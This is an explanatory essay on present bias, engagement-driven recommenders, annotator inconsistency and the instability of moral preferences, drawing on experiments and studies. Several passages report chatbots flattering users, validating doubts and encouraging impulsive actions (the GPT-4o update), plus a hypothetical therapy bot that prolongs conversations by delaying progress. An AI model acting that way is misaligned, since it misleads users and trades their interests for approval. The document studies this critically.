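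Harsanyi's general test compares a person's actual preferences with her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug has a mistaken preference, because he would ask for the right one if he knew the facts. Harsanyi also applies the test to people with very painful illnesses. He presumes that most of them would want to keep taking their painkillers, but Sigmund Freud refused strong ones during his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. Like the people in the cold-water experiment, Freud chose more pain, but he knew what he would gain, and nothing suggests that he was misinformed.

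Harsanyi acknowledges that the test has a practical weakness, because nobody can observe informed preferences directly. An assistant can at least supply a missing fact and see whether the choice changes. For example, it could tell the woman that her teacher has been flattering her and that she can't yet order a meal in Lisbon. She would then enjoy the class less and be less satisfied with her year. If she only wanted pleasant evenings, the assistant should perhaps keep quiet. But if she wants to speak Portuguese, she needs to know, and she would probably be annoyed to learn that the assistant had kept it from her.

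## Choosing for now and choosing in advance

The woman was thinking of future evenings when she told the assistant that she should spend them on Portuguese, but when she put on a film at nine on Tuesday, she was thinking of that evening. Many people plan to do what serves their aims, then do what they enjoy when the time comes. Economists attribute this to present bias, an extra weight on whatever happens now, which they can express by adding one number to the usual formula for discounting the future.

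### The present-bias formula

If u₀ is the utility a person gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities she gets one period later, two periods later and so on, then

value = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The factor δ (delta) stands for ordinary discounting. With a δ of 0.99 per day, each further day of delay reduces an outcome's value by another 1%. The factor β (beta) reduces the value of everything that is not immediate by the same proportion, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias.

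Suppose the woman has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, so she discounts the future only through β. A light film gives her 5 units of utility while she watches it. A demanding film gives her 2 while she watches it and another 4 later, because she keeps thinking about it.

| When she chooses | Light film | Demanding film |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight, for tonight | 5 | 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4 |
| A week ahead | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.6 × (2 + 4) = 3.6 |

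She picks the light film when choosing for tonight and the demanding one when choosing a week ahead. A week ahead, β multiplies everything either film will give her, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and she prefers the demanding film's 6 to the light film's 5. Tonight, β multiplies only the 4 that the demanding film gives her later. Any β below 0.75 would produce the same reversal, because 2 + 4β is then less than 5.

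Impatience alone would not reverse her ranking. If she had no present bias but a low discount factor, with δ well below 1, she might prefer the light film tonight. Moving both films a week into the future would multiply both values by the same number, so she would still prefer the light film. An assistant can therefore represent a very impatient person with one utility function and one discount rate, but it cannot do this for a present-biased person, because her ranking of the same two films on the same evening depends on when it asks.

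### Films, snacks and dull work

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, ran an experiment similar to the film example. They studied choices between what they call vices, which offer a small reward now and a large drawback later, and virtues, which do the opposite. People picked three films from a list of 24 that included light ones, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and demanding ones, such as *Schindler's List*. Most people who picked all three at once chose a light film for the same day, but about six in ten chose a demanding one for the second film, and about seven in ten did for the third.

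The experimenters were also studying a second possible cause of those figures, which is that people who choose several things at once tend to mix them. Someone who has just picked a comedy for tonight may add a war film for later in the week because she wants variety, even if she has no present bias.

Data from a DVD rental company partly avoid this problem, because customers chose films one after another and watched them when they liked. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, compared films that people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, with films they want to watch, such as action films. The same customers kept films of the first kind longer before returning them. They were also slightly more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the worthier one first. Both tendencies fit present bias, though a customer may also keep a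 three-hour documentary longer because she rarely has three hours free. The gap in holding times shrank as customers gained experience with the service.

The snack experiment in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) gives the clearest figures. The experimenters went to banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam and offered 200 employees a free snack, to arrive in a week. The employees could choose an apple, a banana, crisps, nuts or one of two chocolate bars. A week later, the experimenters returned and let everyone choose again. They didn't mention the first choice, and if asked, they claimed not to know what it had been.

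Each employee made the first choice either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and knew at which of these times the snack would arrive. The two choice times and two delivery times gave four groups of 50.

| First choice | Snack arrives | Planned a healthy snack | Planned healthy, then switched | Planned unhealthy, then switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
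| After lunch | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | After lunch | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Across the four groups, about 70 of the 99 employees who had planned to eat fruit changed their minds, compared with about 5 of the 101 who had planned to eat something else. The share choosing fruit fell from half to about a sixth. Careless or indifferent employees would have switched in both directions.

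Failing to foresee hunger does not explain the switches either. Employees in the first and last groups were about as hungry when they planned as when they ate, so they could have predicted their later wishes from their present ones. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is because they are feeling it, but they demand self-control from their future selves that they don't demand from themselves now.

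Economists long tested the formula with money, asking people to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Several of these tests found little or no present bias. But people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, because they can save an early payment or borrow against a later one. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, therefore compared choices about money with choices about work. Over several weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed blurred Greek letters and played parts of Tetris games. They chose how to divide the tasks between two dates, first well in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived.

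When the work was about to start, the students assigned roughly 9% fewer tasks to that day than they had planned. Estimated β was about 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money, so the bias was small for work and nearly absent for money. With a β of 0.89, someone would pick the demanding film in the example whether choosing for tonight or for a week ahead. A person with a β of 0.6 would be more biased than the average student in this experiment, although individuals can differ greatly from the average.

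Laboratory experiments may also understate present bias. Participants usually make many choices, and the experimenters carry out one at random, so a student who says on the day that she will do forty tasks now knows she may not have to. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the work and once when it was imminent, and included a choice whose consequences were immediate and certain. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain. Choosing how to spend an evening at home is more like making that certain choice than making one of many that may not be carried out.

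### Binding oneself

People who know they will change their minds can try to prevent it. Augenblick and colleagues offered the students a chance to make the division of work they chose in advance more likely to count than the one they chose later. More than half accepted when this was free, and those who had shown more present bias about work were more likely to accept, but few would pay for it. We might expect people who understood their present bias and disapproved of it to pay something.

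People may not pay for help sticking to a plan partly because they underestimate their bias toward the present and believe they will stick to the plan anyway. When Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked people to predict how much unpleasant work they would later agree to do, the predictions were too high.

A well-known study suggested that people benefit from deadlines they set themselves. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) had students proofread three texts over three weeks. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who chose their own deadlines came second, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the study with adult participants and did not get the original results. This weakens the claim that people can correct their own reversals by setting rules in advance, though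 it doesn't bear directly on the experiments with films, snacks and Greek letters, which tested whether people reverse their choices. If an assistant suggests that the woman set her own deadlines for her Portuguese homework, there is now less reason to expect them to work.

### Whether to trust the planner

If the assistant knows that she will choose Portuguese for next Tuesday when asked today, but a film when asked on Tuesday, a natural proposal is to follow the advance choice. In the formula, β distorts a choice only when one option's benefits are immediate and the other's are not. A week ahead, both are in the future, so she weighs the evening's boredom and the later benefit on the same scale. The one-way switching in Amsterdam supports this, because people who were merely guessing what they would want later would often have switched in the other direction too. People may also prefer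 the advance choice themselves, as when someone expects to stay up late but wishes she would go to bed.

On Sunday, however, it is easy for the woman to assign herself two hours of irregular verbs on Tuesday, because she doesn't have to do the work yet. One could describe her as impartial between Tuesday's boredom and next summer's fluency, or equally as a manager setting targets for a job she isn't doing. The formula supports the first description only because it defines the extra weight on the present as a distortion. It would fit her choices just as well if she judged the tedium correctly on Tuesday and discounted it on Sunday.

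The Amsterdam results also show that employees' hunger while planning changed their orders, although it had no bearing on what they would want a week later. Among those who were going to get their snack after lunch, 44% of those who planned while hungry ordered something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who planned on a full stomach. Among those choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry, 44% of those who had just eaten ordered fruit, compared with 22% of those who were already hungry. So choosing in advance removes the pull of the immediate reward, but the planner's feelings at the time still influence the choice.

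A change in circumstances can also lead someone to switch. On Sunday the woman did not know that her train would be late on Tuesday and that she would get home exhausted. Suppose a demanding film gives a tired person nothing at the time and only 3 later. Its total is then 3, while the light film's is still 5, so even someone with a β of 1 would switch. An assistant that held her to Sunday's plan would be enforcing a decision she would have made differently on Sunday if she had known how tired she would be.

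A change of this kind can produce switches that look like present bias even when they mostly go one way. The economists Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky have shown how little a choice and a later revision reveal by themselves. Imagine an employee who, four days out of five, will want the chocolate slightly more than the apple, by 1 unit. On the fifth day he will have a big dinner ahead of him and will want the apple much more, by 5 units. When he orders a week ahead, the apple's expected advantage is

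0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2,

so he orders the apple, and four times out of five he exchanges it for chocolate. He is perfectly consistent, and he switches about as often as the hungry employees in Amsterdam did.

This is hard to believe of apples, because most people who planned to eat fruit would have to be insuring themselves against a rare but intense need for it. It is more plausible for larger decisions. People buy refundable tickets and keep gym memberships for similar reasons. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking the employee, both a week ahead and on the day, how much he would pay to have the apple instead. If he is consistent, his answers on the day should average out to his answer in advance, whereas present bias should make them lower on average.

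The assistant could also ask the woman to plan for evenings when she gets home late and tired. If she says she wants to watch a film on those evenings, her film on Tuesday was part of the plan. If she says she wants to study Portuguese even then, but puts on a film anyway, present bias is the likelier explanation. Her answer is still not conclusive, because a rested person may underestimate what tiredness is like, as the well-fed employees seem to have underestimated hunger. It would be stronger evidence if she had already spent several tired evenings on Portuguese and was glad of it afterwards.

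Advance choices therefore deserve the most trust when the planner has done the thing before under similar conditions and nothing relevant has changed since she planned it. They deserve much less when she has never tried the thing and is choosing it for the sort of person she would like to be.

### When a platform sees only the choices people make now

Most systems that learn from people record what they choose in the moment, not what they would choose in advance. A video service, for example, records what its users open and how long they watch, and it recommends more of whatever kept them watching. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when such a service is run for its users' benefit but can observe only their engagement.

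In their model, two processes control each user. Psychologists often call them system 1, which is fast and impulsive, and system 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 2 considers whether a session is worth the time. Once the user has begun, system 1 may keep her there even if the next item is worth nothing to her.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the consequences. The woman opens an app to see news from her friends, which is worth 20 to her. Each minute on the app subtracts 1, since she could be doing something else. System 2 can decide only whether to open the app, and system 1 determines how long she stays.

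| What the app offers | Worth to her | Average minutes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' news only | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Some short videos added | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| More short videos added | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Still more added | 20 | 21, so she deletes the app | 0 |

Each of the first two changes raises engagement and makes her worse off. In the third row she spends almost four times as long on the app as in the first and gets almost nothing out of it. After one more change in the same direction, she quits altogether. Until then, the platform's engagement figures would have kept improving. Kleinberg and colleagues' fuller model produces both long sessions that give users very little and steadily rising engagement that ends abruptly when users go "cold turkey".

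Rising engagement can also benefit users. Suppose the developers had instead added news from her family, so that the app was worth 30 to her and she stayed for 10 minutes. Her engagement would have doubled and her net benefit would have risen from 15 to 20. A platform that compared only the minutes would count both changes as successes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the effect on users depends on the direction in which the content changes, and they characterise the sets of available content for which more engagement doesn't mean more utility. To tell whether rising engagement is helping users, a company would need to know something about what its content does for them, beyond how long they stay.

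### What it costs a user to steer

A user who understands all this could resist by refusing content she doesn't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this would be worth the effort. In its model, system 2 determines whether the user engages with an item, system 1 determines for how long, and an algorithm maximises total engagement. Everyone spends longer on the more tempting of two kinds of item, but some users get more out of the other kind.

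One of Shirali's examples is a man who listens to music at work. Calm music suits him best, but he is also a fan of a certain singer, and once one of her songs comes on, he listens to one after another and gets less done. The service detects that the singer holds his attention. To change what it plays, he has to turn her songs off, giving up some enjoyment now to get calmer music later.

Let r(a) be what he gets from a tempting item and r(b) what he gets from the better one, and let γ (gamma) be the factor by which he discounts each further step. If he accepts whatever comes, he gets r(a) at every step. If he refuses the first tempting item, he gets nothing at that step. But people who truly prefer the singer never refuse her, so his refusal identifies him, and from the next step on he gets r(b). Refusing is worth it if

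γ × r(b) > r(a).

Shirali restates this condition as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that the user takes into account. He should refuse only if his horizon is longer than

r(b) / [r(b) − r(a)].

In the film example, where the better item totals 6 and the tempting one 5, the critical horizon is 6 steps. If the tempting item totaled only 2, the critical horizon would be 1.5 steps. The burden is therefore greatest when the tempting content is nearly as good as the better content. The user moves first in the model and the algorithm responds, but a user whose horizon is too short gives in and ends up serving the algorithm's objective. The algorithm then goes on showing him what it would have shown anyway.

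How hard it is to steer the algorithm also depends on the other users, because it bases its initial estimate of each new user's tastes on everyone else. If people who prefer calm music are common enough, and refuse the singer often enough, the service will play calm music by default and nobody will need much foresight. The formula above applies to people whose tastes are too rare to shift the default.

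Steering could be much easier if the user had a button to show that he doesn't want an item, and clicking it took only a small effort c. He could then make his preference clear while still listening to the singer some of the time, instead of giving up the item entirely. If people spend twice as long on tempting items as on the better ones and c is 0.5, the critical horizon in the example falls from 6 steps to 4.

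The result is purely theoretical. The model assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly infers the strategy of every type of user. A real user would probably find steering the algorithm harder, because she doesn't know how many refusals it takes. But the model does explain why someone can dislike what an app recommends and still not bother to correct it. An observer who inferred her preferences from her behaviour would conclude that she was satisfied.

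### Recommending what people wish they chose

A platform could also ask its users what they would like to want. Poruz Khambatta and colleagues tried this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They built one recommender that predicted what a person would actually choose and another that predicted what the person would ideally choose, and tested both in an experiment with 6,488 participants.

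People clicked on somewhat fewer of the ideal recommendations, but they felt better off and were more likely to consider their time well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service, said they would be more likely to use it again, and believed more strongly that the company cared about their interests. A company that judged the two systems by clicks would have discarded the one its users valued more.

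People gave these answers after a brief session. Someone who has just read something worthy may well say her time was well spent and still not open the app after work the next day. Present bias predicts this kind of gap between what people say they will do and what they do, so an intention to return is weak evidence that someone will. A trial that recorded whether people came back over several months would be more convincing.

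An audit of Twitter found a similar gap between engagement and what users say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for each user with those the user would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

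When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, the amount of angry and hostile material fell. But the new ranking could also reinforce echo chambers, because the remaining posts tended to come from people on the user's own side. When people are asked what they want from their feed, they may not choose what would inform them, and they may not have thought much about their answer.

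If the woman's assistant used a recommender trained on her ideals, it would in effect be following her advance choices on a large scale, with the same weakness. It might fill her list with Portuguese documentaries that she approves of but never watches. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, clicks fell too little for this to have happened to most participants. Designers would still want data on both ideals and clicks, because repeatedly ignored recommendations suggest that an ideal is out of date or was stated only out of politeness.

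### Short-term approval and flattery

Chat assistants give users a different kind of immediate reward. Shirali mentions a therapy chatbot that could keep people talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress. A user who rates such a conversation when it ends has been comforted but hasn't yet felt the effects of the delay. Training on those ratings therefore favours comforting replies, just as training on viewing time favours tempting content.

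In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

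Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the positive results from users. It later wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

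This is the company's own reconstruction, and because the company changed several things at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Experiments since then have tested more directly whether people prefer flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not.

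People who got the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who trained on these ratings would get more flattery. Someone who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise, so the answers did not necessarily serve everyone worse. But flattery makes people surer of themselves whether or not they are right, so the advice is least useful to people who are in the wrong.

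Steve Rathje and colleagues found much the same with political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. People enjoyed talking to a chatbot more when it agreed with them than when it challenged them, but the agreeable chatbot left them with more extreme views and more certainty. The researchers attributed the enjoyment to validation and the shift in views to a one-sided selection of facts. If that is right, developers could make a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to without misleading anyone.

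People apparently discount flattery when they notice it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied a chatbot's friendliness and its readiness to adopt users' opinions in an experiment with 224 people. Agreeing with users made them trust a reserved chatbot more, but it made an already friendly one seem less authentic, and they trusted it less.

The remedy depends on whether they notice. Suppose the woman asks the assistant if her Portuguese is good enough for a job interview in Lisbon. If she knows that its praise is empty but enjoys it anyway, she resembles the employees who planned to eat an apple. The assistant could ask her on a calm day whether she wants honest feedback, and follow that answer later. But if she takes the praise for an honest assessment, she wants the truth both in advance and at the time, and believes she is getting it. Her advance request for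 honesty would then be useless unless someone checked the assistant's answers against how well she speaks Portuguese.

The experiments support the second case more than the first. Rathje and colleagues' participants regarded the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as heavily biased. So the high ratings seem to come partly from mistaken beliefs, and only partly from a preference for pleasant answers over useful ones. The formula with β describes only that preference.

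Evidence from ordinary use suggests that waiting corrects some ratings but not others. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, looking for those that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions the user would not stand by. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than others.

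Users gave lower ratings than usual when there were signs that they had acted on a value judgement the assistant made for them or had followed its script, for example by sending a message it had written. Users who showed signs of having come to believe something false and acted on it still rated the conversations highly. A developer who asked users for their verdict a month later would therefore learn that some regretted sending a message, but not that others still held false beliefs.

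## When the same question gets a different answer on another day

The woman who plans to study Portuguese changes her mind and puts on a film once the evening arrives. People also change their answers when nothing obvious has changed. If the assistant asks her on Monday which of two charities should get £50, it may get a different answer on Thursday, an inconsistency it would miss if it asked only once.

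The best evidence on how often this happens comes from studies in which people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. The person choosing trades off other people's welfare and gives up nothing herself, so the studies show how stable moral answers are but don't directly measure λ, the weight she puts on someone else's welfare relative to her own. The kidney questions are closer to what the assistant would have to ask after someone had decided how much money to give, to find out who should get it.

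### The same patients, ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the patients' characteristics to make the pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed data from the 19 and 52, respectively, who had answered at least half of the questions.

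Participants hardly ever changed their answers to the easy pairs. In the second study, they gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney. On the three pairs that divided people, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain twenty years and could work longer hours, but had no dependants and had waited only three. (The first study had one pair that divided people to the same degree, and its figure was about 10%.)

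Carelessness explains little of this. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, averaging about 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 or 10. If they had been rushing, those answers would have been quicker. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how highly she rated each patient. The closer her ratings of the two patients in a pair, the more often her answer changed, which suggests she found these pairs hard to decide.

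She may also have been indifferent. Someone who rates two patients equally can pick a different one each time without changing her mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would not be indifferent to her choice, so a system that learned from her would need to detect when she rated them almost equally.

### What an instability of 10% means

These percentages measure response instability, which is how often a person departs from her own most frequent answer. It is easy to confuse this with how often two of her answers to the same question conflict. Suppose she gives her usual answer with probability p each time, whatever she said before. Two answers conflict when one is her usual answer and the other isn't, and the probability of this is

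2p(1 − p).

If a person gives her usual answer 90% of the time, her response instability is 10%, but she contradicts herself on 18% of repeated pairs. If she gives it 80% of the time, the figures are 20% and 32%. For a group, the average instability isn't enough to calculate the share of pairs that conflict. If half the group always gives the same answer and the other half has an instability of 20%, the average instability is 10%, but 16% of repeated pairs conflict rather than 18%.

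Someone who was only guessing would have an instability below 50%, because her "usual" answer is whichever one she gave more often. In ten coin tosses, the more frequent side comes up about 6.2 times on average, so guessing ten times would give an instability of 38%. With twenty guesses, the number of times each repeated pair came up in the full second study, it would be about 41%. An average of 14% is therefore about a third of the way from perfect consistency to guessing.

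However, few participants came close to guessing. On each of the three divisive pairs, only eight or nine of about fifty participants gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time, as someone guessing usually would, and between 15 and 23 never changed their answer.

### A larger study, and rules that seem to drift

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks, and the results describe only them. Each session again had 60 pairs, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. The patients now differed in up to eight respects, including their drinking before the diagnosis, convictions for violent crime and number of dependent children.

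Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest where seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher where the characteristics were evenly divided. In one evenly divided pair, the first patient was obese and had no children, but did not drink and had no convictions. The second had a normal weight and three children, but had one drink a day and two convictions. Participants saw each repeated pair six to ten times, so someone choosing at random would average 34% to 38% on this measure. The highest average, 20%, was more than half that level.

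Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how participants decided. They fitted a model to each participant's 60 answers in a session to estimate how much weight she put on each characteristic, then compared the predictions of her models from different sessions. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They call this disagreement "model instability", to distinguish it from a change in the answer to a single repeated question.

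Real changes in a participant's values are hard to separate in practice from errors in estimating them. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so even a participant whose values never changed would get somewhat different weights each time. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by inventing a participant who always followed the same rule. Models of two of her sessions agreed on 89% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two sessions from the same real person agreed on 80%. Models of two different people agreed on 73%. The last two figures can't be directly compared to judge how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people drew on all of their sessions and were therefore more accurate than the single-session models.

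The invented participant also never made a mistake, so comparing real participants with her can't show how much of the gap between 89% and 80% comes from changing values. Someone with fixed values who departed from them at random a tenth of the time would also produce models that disagreed more. A fairer benchmark would have the invented participant change her answers to repeated questions as often as the real participants did.

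### Harder to predict, and harder still later on

People whose answers change are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median for each kind of instability, which put 147 in the more stable half on both measures and 153 in the less stable half on both. They then trained a separate neural network to predict each person's choices, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people who were unstable on both measures. When they trained one language model on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group.

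Some error in predicting a person's answers is unavoidable. If she departs from her usual answer 10% of the time at random, even a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong 10% of the time. Its errors therefore don't by themselves show that it is wrong about her values.

For the people who were unstable on both measures, the models' errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests. Constant random variation would not explain this increase, because it would make a model equally inaccurate tomorrow and next week. The participants' values may have changed, or they may have become more careless as the sessions went on.

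Each session included every repeated pair twice, which makes it possible to check whether participants' values were shifting or they were getting careless. Either should make their answers differ more from those of earlier sessions, but only carelessness should also make them contradict themselves more often within a session.

### People with no opinion

Some answers may also change because the people giving them have no opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse described these "non-attitudes" in 1964. According to the summary by Ghafouri and colleagues, when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated, as if many of them had picked at random. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

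A weak correlation between answers given on different days can mean that people have no opinion, or that they have one but the question is so vague that they read it differently each time. Looking at what else the answers are connected with can help distinguish the two. Ghafouri and colleagues note that non-attitudes do not predict what people do or fit with their attitudes to related matters, whereas a real opinion that a survey measures badly should still show some connection to both.

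They looked for non-attitudes in two collections of human ratings used in research on AI feedback, and they propose four checks for such data:

- The same annotator rates the same item on different occasions. Large differences suggest that she has no opinion.
- She rates two items that mean the same but use different words. Differences suggest that she is constructing her preference from the wording.
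- She sees the same two responses in the opposite order. If her choice follows the position, she is probably trying to finish quickly.
- She rates several items that involve the same value. If her ratings don't fit together, she may have no settled position on it.

An annotator can pass all four checks and still mislead the developers. If she always takes "helpful" to mean informative and a colleague always takes it to mean comforting, each will be consistent, but their ratings will measure different things.

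For the first check, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

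These proportions are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are. The sample contains only inconsistent ratings, and people are more likely to type a greeting twice than a question about ethics. All 25 supposed non-attitudes concerned small talk or simple facts. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about such replies, so they classified exchanges largely by their content. They classified none of the 14 inconsistent ratings on matters of opinion or contested values as non-attitudes. The examples therefore don't show that people lack opinions about the moral questions that matter most for AI alignment.

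The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. In their main analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 20% of the same person's ratings of near-identical prompts conflict, but one of their robustness checks with the same thresholds gave 55%.

The check on wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17% of cases. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One annotator rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. As in the kidney studies, people were more consistent when the answer was obvious.

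The reactor requests also had different average scores, 80 and 65. Random errors would mostly cancel out across a hundred people, so the annotators as a group must have responded to something in the wording. They may have reacted to a superficial feature, such as a more alarming technical term, or they may have thought the two requests meant different things. A single researcher decided whether the requests in each pair meant the same thing.

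### Whether the filter removes noise or people who see both sides

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms and shifts average ratings by about 13 points. If the excluded annotators were guessing, many of the labels that AI systems learn from would be wrong.

The 13 points are the difference in average rating between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, leaving out the less consistent one moves the overall average by only half of that, or about 6.6 points. The 18.6% figure is hard to trace. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half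 and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half, but they don't say how many prompts there were. Leaving out a random half would probably flip some close verdicts too, so the number of flips from a random half would be the right baseline.

A more basic problem is how the researchers decided who was inconsistent. Annotators in PluriHarms did not rate the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

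inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme ÷ expected variance in a random set of her ratings.

A ratio well below 1 counts as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or missing ones. But the prompts within a theme differ. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm and 10 to everything else. Her ratio for self-harm is 0. Another annotator gives 90 to a request for ways to hurt oneself and 10 to a parent's question about what to lock away, and makes similar distinctions in every other theme. Her ratio is about 1, so the filter would remove her, even though she might give exactly the same ratings a week later.

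This could also explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher ratings. Someone who considers a whole topic harmful gives uniformly high scores, while someone who distinguishes between prompts scores some of them low, which lowers her average and raises her ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the strong negative correlation between a person's ratio and her average rating (−0.65) as evidence that unstable judgements are more permissive, but it could equally mean that people who make distinctions are more permissive.

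The filter may still catch some people who weren't paying attention, since a person who guesses will also have a ratio near 1. One could test this with the existing data by checking whether annotators with high ratios also gave very different ratings to prompts with the same meaning. If they did, the filter is mostly removing noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting AI systems. They found that age, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent annotators were, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting a different kind of annotator.

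The kidney studies did repeat identical questions, and their results suggest that filtering out people who change their answers could also remove thoughtful people. Participants were less stable if they seemed to take more characteristics into account or took longer on average. If Keswani and colleagues had excluded the less stable half, the remaining participants would have relied on fewer characteristics, on average, than those excluded. In the extreme case, someone who considers only criminal convictions will never waver between the childless patient and the father of three with a record, because she ignores his children.

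That evidence also has a weakness, because if someone answers at random, a statistical model of her answers will have small, accidental weights on all eight characteristics, and she will seem to have considered them all. The people who were unstable on both measures seemed to use the most characteristics, but they also answered faster than people whose answers changed while their weights stayed the same. Some people in the first group were probably thinking hard about difficult cases and others hurrying.

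Easy questions would help to separate inattentive respondents from those who find some choices hard. A person who contradicts herself when one of two patients is better off on seven counts out of eight is probably not paying attention. If a person is steady on the easy pairs but wavers on the hard ones, her wavering shows which cases she finds close. Those inconsistent answers are worth keeping, but a filter based only on overall consistency would treat both people the same way.

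Repeating questions is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget in their example. But twenty repeats can identify only the most inconsistent annotators. Someone who guesses between two options will contradict herself on about ten of the twenty. Someone with a response instability of 10% will do so on about four, and someone with 20% on about six, but chance can easily move either number by two.

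### Telling error, missing opinion and a change of mind apart

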